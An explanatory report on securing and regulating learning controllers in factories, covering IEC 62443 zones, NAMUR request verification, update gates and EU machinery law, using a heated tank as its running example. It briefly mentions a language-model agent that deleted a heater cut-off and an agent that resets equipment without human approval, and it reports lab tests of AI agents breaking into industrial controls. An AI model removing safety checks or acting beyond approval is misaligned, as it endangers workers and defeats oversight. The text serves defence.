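### Zones and conduits

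The usual method comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Engineers group devices with the same security needs into zones. They connect the zones only through conduits, which are controlled connections such as a firewall or the gateway that passes setpoints to the tank's PLC. A conduit carries only approved traffic.

The table divides the tank's factory into five zones and assumes that operators may choose setpoints between 60 and 85 °C.

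| Zone | What it contains | Worst immediate effect on the tank if an intruder controls only this zone |
|---|---|---|
| Business | The computer that schedules batches | The tank makes the wrong batch |
| Learning | The learning system and the digital twin | The tank stays at 78 or 82 °C |
| Supervision | The operator's screen and the historian | The tank stays at 60 or 85 °C while the screen shows something else |
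| Control | The PLC, the first probe and the heater | The heater runs at full power until the trip acts at 95 °C |
| Safety | The second probe, the logic unit and the contactor | The tank shuts down, or loses its trip without anyone noticing |

An intruder would need to break into both the control zone and the safety zone to push the tank past 100 °C. On a single undivided network, breaking into the scheduling computer might be enough.

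CISA says this kind of division is often the main line of defence in OT, but warns that engineers can misconfigure it or write rules that let too much through. Attackers can reach even a zone with no network connection. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, recounts that in 2010 the Stuxnet software entered an isolated Iranian enrichment plant on a USB drive.

Each zone should also be able to run by itself for a while. If the tank's PLC had to contact a login server in the business zone before it accepted a command, a fault there would stop the tank.

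### Security levels

IEC 62443 defines four security levels. Each describes the kind of intruder that a zone should withstand.

| Level | Intruder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident | A technician who plugs a laptop into the wrong socket |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | Someone who finds the operator's screen on the internet and guesses the password |
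| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group that knows how to program the PLC |
| 4 | An attacker with sophisticated means, the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation | A state that builds a copy of the plant to practise on |

Unlike safety integrity levels, these levels don't give probabilities of failure, because attackers choose where and when to attack.

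The standard distinguishes the security level a zone needs from the level its equipment can provide and the level the zone achieves in practice. A PLC that supports passwords but runs without one achieves a lower level than it could. The standard also sorts its requirements into seven areas, and a zone can need a different level in each. The tank's control zone might need level 3 for the integrity of its commands but only level 1 for confidentiality, since a stolen temperature reading reveals little.

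### Least privilege, identities and logs

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. The tank's learning system, for example, might be allowed only to read a few values and propose one. CISA recommends granting powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, for example to a supplier's engineer during a two-hour maintenance period. Remote users should connect through a single hardened computer that requires a second proof of identity, and the plant should record what they do.

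Operators at older plants often share one account, which CISA tolerates if other safeguards are in place. A learning controller should never use that account. If a temperature setpoint changes and the log shows only "operator", nobody can tell whether a person or the software changed it. The plant also couldn't block the software without locking out the operators. The same problems arise if two AI components share an account, so each needs its own.

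A useful log records what the software requested as well as what the plant did. Suppose the tank is at 85 °C, the learning controller requests a power of 0.8, and the safety filter cuts it to 0.425. Recording both numbers lets an engineer see that the controller keeps requesting too much heat, which a log containing only 0.425 would hide. The log should also identify the model version and the readings it used. One record a minute is about half a million records a year, which take up little storage.

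CISA advises plants to send logs out of the OT network over a link that gives the log server no control over the plant. An intruder who later takes over the PLC can't erase the copies already sent.

### Commands that are safe only one at a time

Permissions apply to single commands, so a series of permitted commands can still do harm. Suppose the gateway checked only the size of each setpoint change and allowed up to 2 °C. Six permitted changes would raise the setpoint from 80 to 92 °C and bring the tank to 90.9 °C, past its operating limit. Restricting the setpoint to a fixed range of 78 to 82 °C prevents this, however many changes the software makes.

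Commands to different machines can also clash, even when each is acceptable for its own machine. Suppose the factory has ten such tanks, each heater draws 100 kW at full power, and the site's supply can deliver 500 kW. Holding all ten tanks at 80 °C takes 300 kW. Each tank that goes to full power adds 70 kW, so two can run at full power at once, but a third brings the total to 510 kW. The main breaker then cuts power to the whole line, including its pumps.

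A plant-wide check can add up the demand and refuse the third request. It has to handle requests one at a time and reserve power for each one it approves. If it compares three simultaneous requests separately with the present demand of 300 kW, each appears to raise the total to only 370 kW, and it approves all three. The check also has to count equipment that people start by hand. With two tanks at full power, an operator who switches on an 80 kW mixer overloads the supply just as a third tank would.

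Nobody can list every dangerous combination in a large plant. Plant-wide checks therefore work best for shared quantities that engineers can measure and add up, such as electricity, steam or the space left in a waste tank.

### NAMUR Open Architecture

The process-industry association NAMUR designed NAMUR Open Architecture so that new software can provide advice on running a plant without joining its core control system. According to Control Global's *NAMUR blazes trail toward open control*, its first principle is that it must not compromise the plant's safety or availability. The existing controllers stay as they are, and the optimisation software runs beside them.

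*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes the three domains of the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA). Core process control contains the existing controllers. Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation is a buffer where the plant's owner decides what enters and leaves. Central monitoring and optimisation is outside that buffer and can use newer office technology. Software outside core process control may read the plant's data but may not write to the controllers.

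To change anything, the software submits a request, which goes through a procedure called verification of request. For the tank, a request to hold 82 °C would pass through five steps:

1. Authentication and authorisation confirm who sent the request and whether that sender has permission to make it.
2. Verification applies rules that the plant's owner has written, such as a range of 78 to 82 °C.
3. Mapping translates "hold 82 °C" into a new value at a particular address in the PLC.
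4. Acceptance checks that the plant is ready, including whether any staff needed for the change are present.
5. Mapping verification checks that the change is still necessary and possible. If one request involves several changes, the plant makes all of them or none.

The servers timestamp and store every request and reply. The replies show progress but not how the plant works inside, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*. This denies some useful information to an attacker who has taken over the optimisation software.

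Pakala and Diedrich built a prototype around a water tank. Outside software could only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed. When a request came to close the valve, a server first read the water level and refused if it was below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum.

That check relied on the same level sensor as the tank's controller. If the sensor stuck at a high reading, the procedure would approve the closure with the tank nearly empty. NAMUR also wants plants to automate the acceptance step as far as possible. Automation makes the procedure faster but removes a person who might have doubted the sensor.

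The all-or-nothing rule covers the parts of a single request, so it would not catch three separate requests that together overload the electricity supply. The owner would have to write a verification rule for the total electricity demand.

The architecture suits software that adjusts setpoints every few minutes or hours. A learned controller that moves valves directly, like the one at Yokkaichi, performs core control, so a plant should treat it as part of the core control domain.

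### Zero trust in a factory

Devices in the same zone often accept each other's commands without verifying them. Zero trust replaces this automatic trust with a check of each access request, based on identity, context and risk. It is designed as if an intruder were already inside. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published guidance on zero trust for OT.

Zero trust supplements zones rather than replacing them. *Zero Trust in OT*, by Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security products, notes that in August 2024 ISA published a guide to reaching zero-trust goals with the existing IEC 62443 standards.

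CISA calls the wholesale use of office security methods in OT neither reasonable nor feasible. The table shows where its advice departs from them.

| Usual office practice | Problem in a factory | CISA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the network to find every device | A scan can knock an old controller offline | Listen to existing traffic instead |
| Refuse anyone who fails a login check | An operator may need access in an emergency | Prepare emergency accounts that expire and that staff audit closely |
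| Install security updates quickly | An update may stop production | Wait for planned maintenance unless the risk is unusually high, and isolate weak equipment until then |
| Run security software on every computer | Old controllers can't run it, and it may void a warranty | Monitor the network, and look for unexpected programs or settings |
| Use one login system for the whole company | A stolen office password may open the plant | Keep the plant's login system separate |
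| Disconnect a suspect computer at once | The process may depend on it | Agree with operators what can run in isolation, and for how long |

Emergency accounts are the riskiest of these compromises, because an intruder can use them too. For the tank, a physical switch that can only turn the heater off would be better, because an operator can use it without logging in and a remote intruder cannot operate it.

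Intruders often avoid malicious software and use the plant's own programming tools, so their activity looks like ordinary work. CISA suggests defining which actions are valid and raising an alarm for anything else. For the tank, a rule could forbid changes to the PLC's program outside a maintenance period. Such a rule doesn't rely on training data, so gradual poisoning of that data can't change it.

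The guidance does not measure how much each of its recommendations reduces risk. Much of it also depends on equipment that can check identities, and many old controllers can't. CISA's long-term remedy is to buy better equipment as the old wears out. In a plant that replaces its controllers every 25 years, this could take until the 2050s.

### The Self-X framework

Some researchers want a single design that covers autonomy, human control and security. In 2025, Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues proposed one called the Self-X-based secure human-cyber-physical system, which distributes their 23 "self-" principles among four modules.

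| Module | Purpose | Some of its principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People supervise the system and approve critical decisions | Self-awareness, self-perception |
| Digital twin | Simulation, prediction and optimisation | Self-optimising, self-adapting |
| Physical twin | The machines that do the work | Self-maintenance, self-assembly |
| Cybersecurity | Detection and containment of attacks | Self-protecting, self-security, self-healing |

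The framework treats security as one of its four main parts, which is better than adding it at the end. It also lets people take part in the response to an attack. For example, an operator could authorise a reset after the system detects a breach. For a tank, this is safer than letting an agent reset equipment without human approval, as Le and Stadler's agent does.

The principles are too loosely defined for an engineer to test, though. The table that is meant to merge 48 terms from the literature into these principles omits four of the terms, including self-regulating, which is probably the closest to what a control loop does. It also lists self-tuning as a separate principle, although the paper defines it as a synonym for self-optimisation.

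A more serious problem is that Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues apply self-governance to all four modules, including one whose purpose is to let people approve critical decisions. They define self-governance as operation without centralised oversight and include in it self-determination, which covers a system's ability to set its own goals. This is hard to reconcile with human approval. If the tank's learning system selects 92 °C as the best temperature, something outside it has to be able to reject that setting. The principle of self-governance does not specify what that is, as zones and verification of requests do.

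The cybersecurity module can isolate or repair any machine in the factory, so an intruder who took it over could also stop any machine. It would need narrow permissions of its own.

Sadeqi Bajestani and colleagues call the framework conceptual. They discuss possible uses in unlit factories, in small companies with humanoid robots and in aerospace, but they have not tested the design in a factory. A company could use the four modules as a planning checklist, but they are not evidence that the parts would work together.

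### One bad command

Suppose the tank's PLC receives an order to hold 105 °C. With no other protection, the tank would pass the trip limit in the third minute. The table shows how each layer would respond, depending on where the order came from. It assumes that the probe is accurate.

| Layer | An intruder forges the order on the link from the learning system | The learning system itself sends it | An intruder enters it from the engineering computer |
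|---|---|---|---|
| Signed models and checked training data | No effect | Prevents it only if the checks expose the altered model or bad data | No effect |
| Signed messages | Stop it | Let it through | Let it through if the computer holds a valid key |
| Gateway that accepts only 78 to 82 °C | Stops it | Stops it | The order bypasses the gateway |
| Barrier filter in the PLC | Keeps the tank below 90 °C | Keeps the tank below 90 °C | The intruder can delete the filter |
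| Hardware limit of 0.35 on heater power | Keeps the tank from passing 90 °C | Keeps the tank from passing 90 °C | Keeps the tank from passing 90 °C |
| Independent safety system | Would act at 95 °C | Would act at 95 °C | Would act at 95 °C, unless the computer can reprogram it too |

The gateway's range check is the cheapest measure that fully addresses the first two cases. The engineering computer is a shared weakness of several layers because it may hold the signing key and can change both the setpoint and the filter. In the Triton attack, intruders also reached the safety controllers.

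Counting layers can therefore be misleading. One attack from the engineering computer could defeat the signatures, the gateway and the filter together, just as a power surge could disable both the heater control and the trip. A fourth layer that the same computer can change would not help against such an attack.

The temperature probe is another shared weakness, because an error in its reading affects the barrier filter, the operator's screen and any verification step that uses it. Stuxnet exploited this kind of dependence by feeding operators false sensor data while it damaged the centrifuges, as Booz Allen describes. The gateway's range, the hardware limit and the trip would still work, because they don't use this probe.

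### The present threat

Many attackers don't need advanced tools, because some plants leave their equipment open to the internet. According to the Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), US agencies found that pro-Russian activist groups were reaching OT devices through poorly secured remote-screen connections. The agencies rated these groups less sophisticated than the most capable attackers. In April the World Economic Forum (2026) reported another US warning about attacks on internet-connected OT devices used in sectors such as energy and water.

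Until recently, attackers needed to understand industrial equipment to do more than press buttons on an exposed screen. Specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say AI is dramatically lowering this barrier, though it also gives defenders new abilities.

Booz Allen tested AI agents against industrial systems in an isolated laboratory and released the results in October 2026. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapting when blocked and moving physical equipment. Starting from a compromise at the network's edge, they reached a control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the 16 minutes also included moving equipment.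 On either account, many factories could not get an engineer on site that quickly at night.

Booz Allen sells products that defend against AI-driven attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. The 16-minute figure also excludes the time needed to breach the network's edge. The tests are good evidence that current models can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment, but weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a plant with a well-divided network.

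The test results are also relevant to how factories choose security levels. Knowledge of industrial control is one of the main differences between an attacker at level 2 and one at level 3. If an AI agent supplies that knowledge, a person with general skills and a small budget matches a level 3 attacker in at least that respect. A factory that chose level 2 because it assumed skilled attackers would not target it should reconsider.

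Criminals already use such agents in real break-ins. In a November alert, reproduced in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had used an AI framework called ARTEX since at least August. It listed manufacturing among the targeted industries and reported that some attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, treats ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that a presidential order requires the term.

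The attacks in these alerts run from reconnaissance to data theft. There is evidence from real attacks that AI agents can break into companies, but so far only laboratory evidence that they can move factory equipment.

An attack on a company's computers can stop its factories without anyone tampering with a machine. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025, and production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers.

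### Isolation

An automatic response to an attack has the advantage of speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically. But CISA warns that suddenly isolating OT systems can disrupt a process and even cause an accident. The FBI itself advises organisations to check suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because an address that once belonged to an attacker may now belong to a harmless service.

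A factory can follow both kinds of advice by deciding separately for each conduit whether software may cut it automatically. If software cuts the tank's link to the learning system, the PLC keeps the last setpoint and nothing dangerous happens, so the software can do this within seconds without permission. Cutting the link to the operator's screen leaves the operator unable to monitor the tank, so a person should make that decision, preferably after sending someone to stand beside the tank.

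CISA recommends deciding in advance which systems to disconnect, when, and who may do it. In one of its examples, an intruder has reached the safety network, and shutting the plant down may limit the harm to financial loss. In the other, the intruder has reached only an engineering computer that is already disconnected, so production can probably continue. By the same reasoning, the tank should not run without a trustworthy trip, because a stuck heater could cause harm in just over three minutes.

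### Manual running

A plant that has lost its control network may still be able to run by hand, but more slowly. Suppose an operator has to look after all ten tanks with a separate thermometer and the local heater controls, and needs a minute for each. This is safe if the heaters are set to a fixed power of 0.3, because a tank in a 20 °C room then can't settle above 80 °C.

During warm-up at full power, a cold tank reaches the trip limit in just over nine minutes, but the operator returns only every ten. The manual procedure should therefore limit warm-up power to 0.35, even though each warm-up then takes much longer.

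Operators also need instructions they can use without the network. CISA recommends keeping descriptions of how the controls work, lists of inputs and outputs, and printouts of the control logic. A printed page that gives 0.3 as the right power for 80 °C would be enough to keep the tank running.

### Trusted backups

To restore a PLC, engineers need licensed programming software on site and the PLC's program, list of inputs and outputs, and starting values. CISA warns against using the historian in place of backups, even if it holds some of this information, and recommends a full backup immediately before and after every change. For a learning controller, the backup should also include the model, the safety filter's settings and the list of approved versions.

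A backup is useful only if nobody has tampered with it. Engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint of each file and check it later, but an intruder who can alter both the file and the stored fingerprint can make them match. At least one copy of each should therefore stay offline. Engineers should also compare the restored program with the one that is running, using a clean computer, because a compromised computer could falsely report a match.

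CISA advises testing backups regularly on spare equipment. A test also shows how long recovery would take. If a factory has 40 PLCs and each takes two hours to restore and check, four engineers need 20 hours of uninterrupted work. Standby controllers could shorten recovery for the most important machines.

After an attack, engineers should test the tank's independent safety system first, then restore the PLC with its simple feedback rule, and then the operator's screen. The learning system can come last, because the tank can hold 80 °C without it. Before reconnecting it, engineers should remove readings taken during the attack from its training data.

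## Testing, approving and regulating a controller that changes

Approval usually covers a fixed design. An inspector examines a machine and its control program, and the approval holds as long as neither changes in a way that affects safety. Online learning keeps changing the controller after the inspection.

Suppose an inspector approves the tank's controller on Monday, when it estimates the heater's strength at 10, and by Friday it has revised the estimate to 8. To warm the tank from 80 to 83 °C in one minute, the controller would have set the power to 0.6 on Monday but sets it to 0.75 on Friday. The new setting is right if the heater has weakened, but if a slipping probe caused the revision, the tank heats to 84.5 °C. The inspector can't tell from Monday's inspection which is the case.

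Engineers can approve a range of changes in advance, or they can test each changed version before it takes control. The first method suits the tank's controller because it has only two learned numbers, and engineers can test the extremes of both. Nobody can test every combination of the thousands of numbers in a neural network, so each new version needs its own tests.

### The update gate

With an update gate, a copy of the controller learns while the approved version runs the plant. The copy takes over only after it has passed a series of tests. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for that purpose, where tests are simple and quick to repeat, and then on more realistic equipment outside production. The software should go into the plant for further tests only after sufficient testing on that equipment.

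As its first check, the tank's gate could block any update that changes the estimated heater strength by more than 10% until a test confirms the new value. The test holds the power at 0.3 for one minute and 0.6 for the next, then compares the two temperature changes. The changes differ by 3 degrees if the heater strength is 10 and by about 2.4 degrees if it is 8. If the probe's reading drifts steadily downward, it adds the same error to both changes, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

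A threshold of 10% suits this tank. If the true strength is 10 and the estimate is 9, the controller overshoots by at most 1 degree in a minute, so a recipe that calls for 89 °C would not take the tank past 90 °C. The gate has to measure each change from the last value that a test confirmed. If it compared each update only with the previous one, four reductions of 9% could lower the estimate from 10 to 6.9 without triggering a test.

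Next, engineers simulate the new version running for many days with different room temperatures and heater strengths. They should also start some runs in states the tank should never reach, such as 92 °C. Such a run would have revealed that the language-model agent had deleted the heater cut-off above 90 °C. But a simulator built from the same records as the controller may contain the same mistakes.

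In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real PLC runs the new version while a computer imitates the tank, sending temperature signals and receiving heater commands. This reveals problems that a pure simulation can miss. If the PLC takes slightly over a minute to run the new model, for example, its commands arrive a cycle late and the temperature overshoots.

The new version then runs alongside the old one without controlling the process. It receives live readings and records the commands it would have sent, which engineers can compare with the old controller's. This comparison doesn't show how the process would respond to the new version's commands. For example, a new version with a feedback strength of 0.2 would make the tank's temperature swing if it were in control. But while the old controller keeps the tank within half a degree of 80 °C, the powers the two propose never differ by more than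 0.075, so the problem isn't apparent until the new version takes over.

A limited release can expose this fault with little risk. The new version controls one of the factory's ten tanks, and its power command may differ from the old controller's by at most 0.05. The temperature then swings by only about a third of a degree either way, but it reverses direction every minute, which an engineer would notice. The limited release should last until the tank has gone through a warm-up, a change of product and a shutdown.

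The last part of the gate is an automatic return to the old version. The tank's engineers could set this to happen if the temperature passes 83 °C, if the model's predictions are off by more than 1 °C for three minutes in a row, or if a command fails to arrive. With a check every minute and an immediate switch, the 83 °C threshold keeps the tank just below 90 °C even if the new version suddenly requests full power. CISA also recommends thresholds at which a plant falls back to a system without AI.

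After a return to the previous version, the new version should stay out of service until an engineer has found the cause of the problem. The learning system should also not be permitted to change the thresholds for approving updates, because a bad update could then loosen the tests for the next one.

### What testing cannot show about rare events

A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at random, on average r times a year, the chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−rN). That chance drops to 5% when rN is about 3. After N years without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N a year.

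| Operation without a failure | Rate that it rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One week on ten tanks | More than 16 failures a year on each tank |
| Four years on one tower, as at Yokkaichi | More than one failure every 16 months |
| One year on ten tanks | More than one failure every 3.3 years on each tank |
| 6,000 years on one tank | More than one failure in 2,000 years |

The last row corresponds to the tank's target of one harmful event in 2,000 years, and no factory can run the test that target requires. But the target includes the protection provided by the trip, so the controller itself is allowed to cause overheating once in ten years. To confirm that rate, engineers need 30 tank-years without overheating, which they can get by running ten tanks for three years.

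Frequent learning makes the problem harder. If the factory installs a new version every week, it collects only the evidence in the first row for each version. Evidence from earlier years counts only if engineers can show that the new version behaves like the old ones wherever it matters for safety.

A fast computer could simulate 6,000 years of the tank's operation in minutes, but the simulation could test the controller only against faults that somebody had thought to include, such as a stuck heater.

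DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, states that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems, and that tiny changes in conditions can sometimes greatly change an AI system's decision. Good test results at 80.0 °C and 80.2 °C may therefore be little evidence of how a neural network will behave at 80.1 °C. This is a good reason to base the safety case on the hardware power limit and the trip, which engineers can check without understanding the network.

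### The guidance from nine agencies

The guidance that CISA published in December 2025 came from nine agencies in seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers should build it securely, and what staff need to learn.
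2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and examine the data, the supplier and the existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, regular audits and testing.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. The introduction calls these "safety and security practices", but the content is the same.

Under the second principle, owners should first check whether an established technology would be good enough. For the tank, the ordinary feedback rule already corrects most disturbances within a few minutes, so a learning controller would have to save enough energy, or improve the product enough, to cover the cost of testing and protecting it.

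The agencies are cautious about AI that directly influences control, and if it changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person has to intervene. They advise more firmly against language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. Language models have become much more capable since that advice was published, but one that replaced the tank's trip would still need about 600 faultless trials, like any other learned trip.

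The agencies also recommend continually refining models with new plant data. Because that data may be faulty or poisoned, this is safe only if plants also follow the agencies' advice to validate models in simulation before installing them.

Everything in the document is voluntary, but a factory can make parts of it binding on suppliers through its contracts. The agencies suggest requiring suppliers to disclose any AI in a product, to report signs that the AI may act inappropriately, and to let the operator switch AI features off. They acknowledge that existing international AI standards mainly suit office IT, so a buyer has few AI standards for OT to cite in a contract.

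### The EU Machinery Regulation

Europe is closer to having binding rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers new machinery and safety components, including software sold separately to perform a safety function. A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties as a manufacturer.

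The regulation's definition of machinery requires a drive system and at least one moving part, so the heated tank alone would probably fall outside it. Adding a motor-driven stirrer could bring the tank within the regulation.

The strictest procedure applies to safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and ensure a safety function. A manufacturer can't approve these alone. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must examine a sample of the product, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit. For a complete machine, the procedure covers only the self-evolving safety system. If that system already has its own certificate, the machine doesn't need another one just because it contains the system.

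A controller that only saves electricity doesn't trigger this procedure, because it doesn't ensure a safety function. A learned camera system that stops the stirrer when somebody reaches in could trigger it. Manufacturers can generally assess machinery themselves if it isn't on the regulation's special lists.

Annex III of the regulation contains the technical requirements. The table lists those most relevant to learning, with possible ways to meet them on a stirred tank.

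| Requirement in Annex III | Possible measure on the tank |
|---|---|
| A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space | Fixed limits on heater power, stirrer speed and setpoint |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase | An update gate, or a tested range for every learned number |
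| People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe | A switch that stops learning and restores the ordinary feedback rule |
| A self-evolving machine must record the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year | A log of readings and decisions |
| A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload | A dated list of versions |
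| Critical software and data need adequate protection against accidental or deliberate corruption | Signed models and restricted access |
| The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not | A record of who changed what |

The requirements on task limits and correction apply even to self-evolving controllers that have no safety function. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

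The regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards from any change in the machine's behaviour that was intended and foreseeable when the machine went on sale. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must have the affected parts assessed again.

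This approach suits a controller with tested learning limits. If the manufacturer's assessment allows heater strengths from 8 to 12, a change from 10 to 9 is part of the plan. If a factory later lets the controller run so much closer to the trip limit that it needs a better safety system, the factory may have made a substantial modification. An unplanned update could increase the risk slightly without requiring a new protective measure, and it would then not trigger reassessment. A factory therefore shouldn't rely on the legal threshold to decide when to test.

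The supporting documents are late. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that officials were reviewing about 670 existing standards and that guidance on AI was still pending in April. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until their expiry dates, but some products will need a supplementary certificate for the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

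### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Online learning clearly fits the term, but specialists disagree about whether a frozen model does.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the law covers pre-trained neural networks and frozen reinforcement-learning policies, because the law addresses the unpredictable behaviour that machine learning produces, whether or not learning continues. In a presentation on machinery law, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) instead lists fully trained systems among those that the AI provisions do not cover.

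Both sides can find support in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the regulation's aims. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model meets the first condition, at least once it is installed. It may not meet the second, because its behaviour comes from data rather than programmed rules.

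Recital 54 gives the reasons for stricter assessment: dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network can have all four, which supports Intertek's argument about the purpose of the law. But the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrower reading, because a frozen model can't change. Neither reading is safe to rely on until the Commission or a court has addressed the question, and only a court's answer would be binding.

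Commercial interests also differ. Intertek sells certification, so a broad reading would bring it more work, while the narrow one would save manufacturers time and money.

The choice matters less for devices that detect people and for logic units that ensure safety functions, because they are on a second list in the regulation. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (officially recognised European standards) that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such standards for the AI part, a frozen camera system that detects people would need a notified body under either reading.

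The recitals don't settle whether a safety component counts as partly self-evolving if engineers install a newly retrained, frozen model in it every month. The product's behaviour changes over time, although no single version evolves. The manufacturer could argue that people control each change, while a regulator could reply that the product as a whole is partly self-evolving.

The Commission is preparing a guide that may clarify the point. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four draft chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against corruption. In October, the editorial group had still not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be legally binding. In early December, with less than seven weeks left before the Regulation applies, a manufacturer of a frozen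 safety model would be wise to consult a notified body before selling it.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Some machinery would have had to meet these as well as the Machinery Regulation, but Regulation 2026/1744 changed that when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the 2026 regulation's text.

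The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, but its detailed requirements no longer apply to that AI directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

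The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects whether AI in a machine counts as high-risk under these rules. It does only if the AI is either a safety component or itself a product under the Machinery Regulation, and the product needs third-party assessment. If frozen models do not need third-party assessment, the requirements due in 2028 may not apply to them either.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. Software used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This test can be hard to apply, as the tank's energy-saving controller shows. If the controller sticks at full power, the tank depends on the trip to prevent harm. With the hardware limit on heater power, the same failure would normally be harmless, so the manufacturer would have a much stronger argument that the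 controller isn't a safety component.

For industry, the main argument for the change is that it avoids duplicate work. The amendment's justification is that the two laws might overlap and that machinery has particular needs. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk organisation, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. It adds that the requirements for high-risk AI have not been abandoned.

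Trade unions have grounds to object, because the new machinery requirements do not have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for employers who use high-risk AI. These employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and must inform workers before introducing it. Member states can fill the gap, since the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect people who use machines, but protection could then differ between countries.

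For machinery, the AI Act's high-risk requirements could also be delayed, because they depend on the Commission writing new rules in time and on neither the European Parliament nor the Council objecting. The requirements will apply automatically to products still in Section A on 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

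### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of connected hardware and software in general, and would apply to many PLCs, gateways and control programs. The Machinery Regulation addresses tampering that could make a machine dangerous, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act also protects confidential data, such as the tank's recipe.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
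| 11 September 2026 | Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | The latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

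Manufacturers therefore face two sets of cybersecurity requirements that take effect nearly eleven months apart. Many of the position papers the European Commission received contained requests to delay the machinery rules until both sets could start together. In April 2026 the Commission said it foresaw no delay and was giving priority to standards instead. The main standard, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026.

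The industry's complaint is reasonable, because a company may have to redesign or document the same controller twice. But a delay would have let manufacturers go on selling new machines without an explicit duty to protect safety-critical software from tampering.

### A different approach in the United States

The United States relies more on what the factory does than on approval of the product. The nine-agency guidance is voluntary there too, but the workplace regulator OSHA has a binding process safety standard that requires plants holding large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals to manage changes. Before such a plant changes its process technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the effect on safety and inform and train the affected workers. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt.

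The OSHA standard predates modern learning controllers, so it doesn't specify when a model update counts as a change. An update that lets a reactor run hotter would probably count. The standard is hard to apply to a controller that revises its own parameters every minute, because nobody can review each revision beforehand. The plant could instead review the limits on learning once, and again before anyone widens them.
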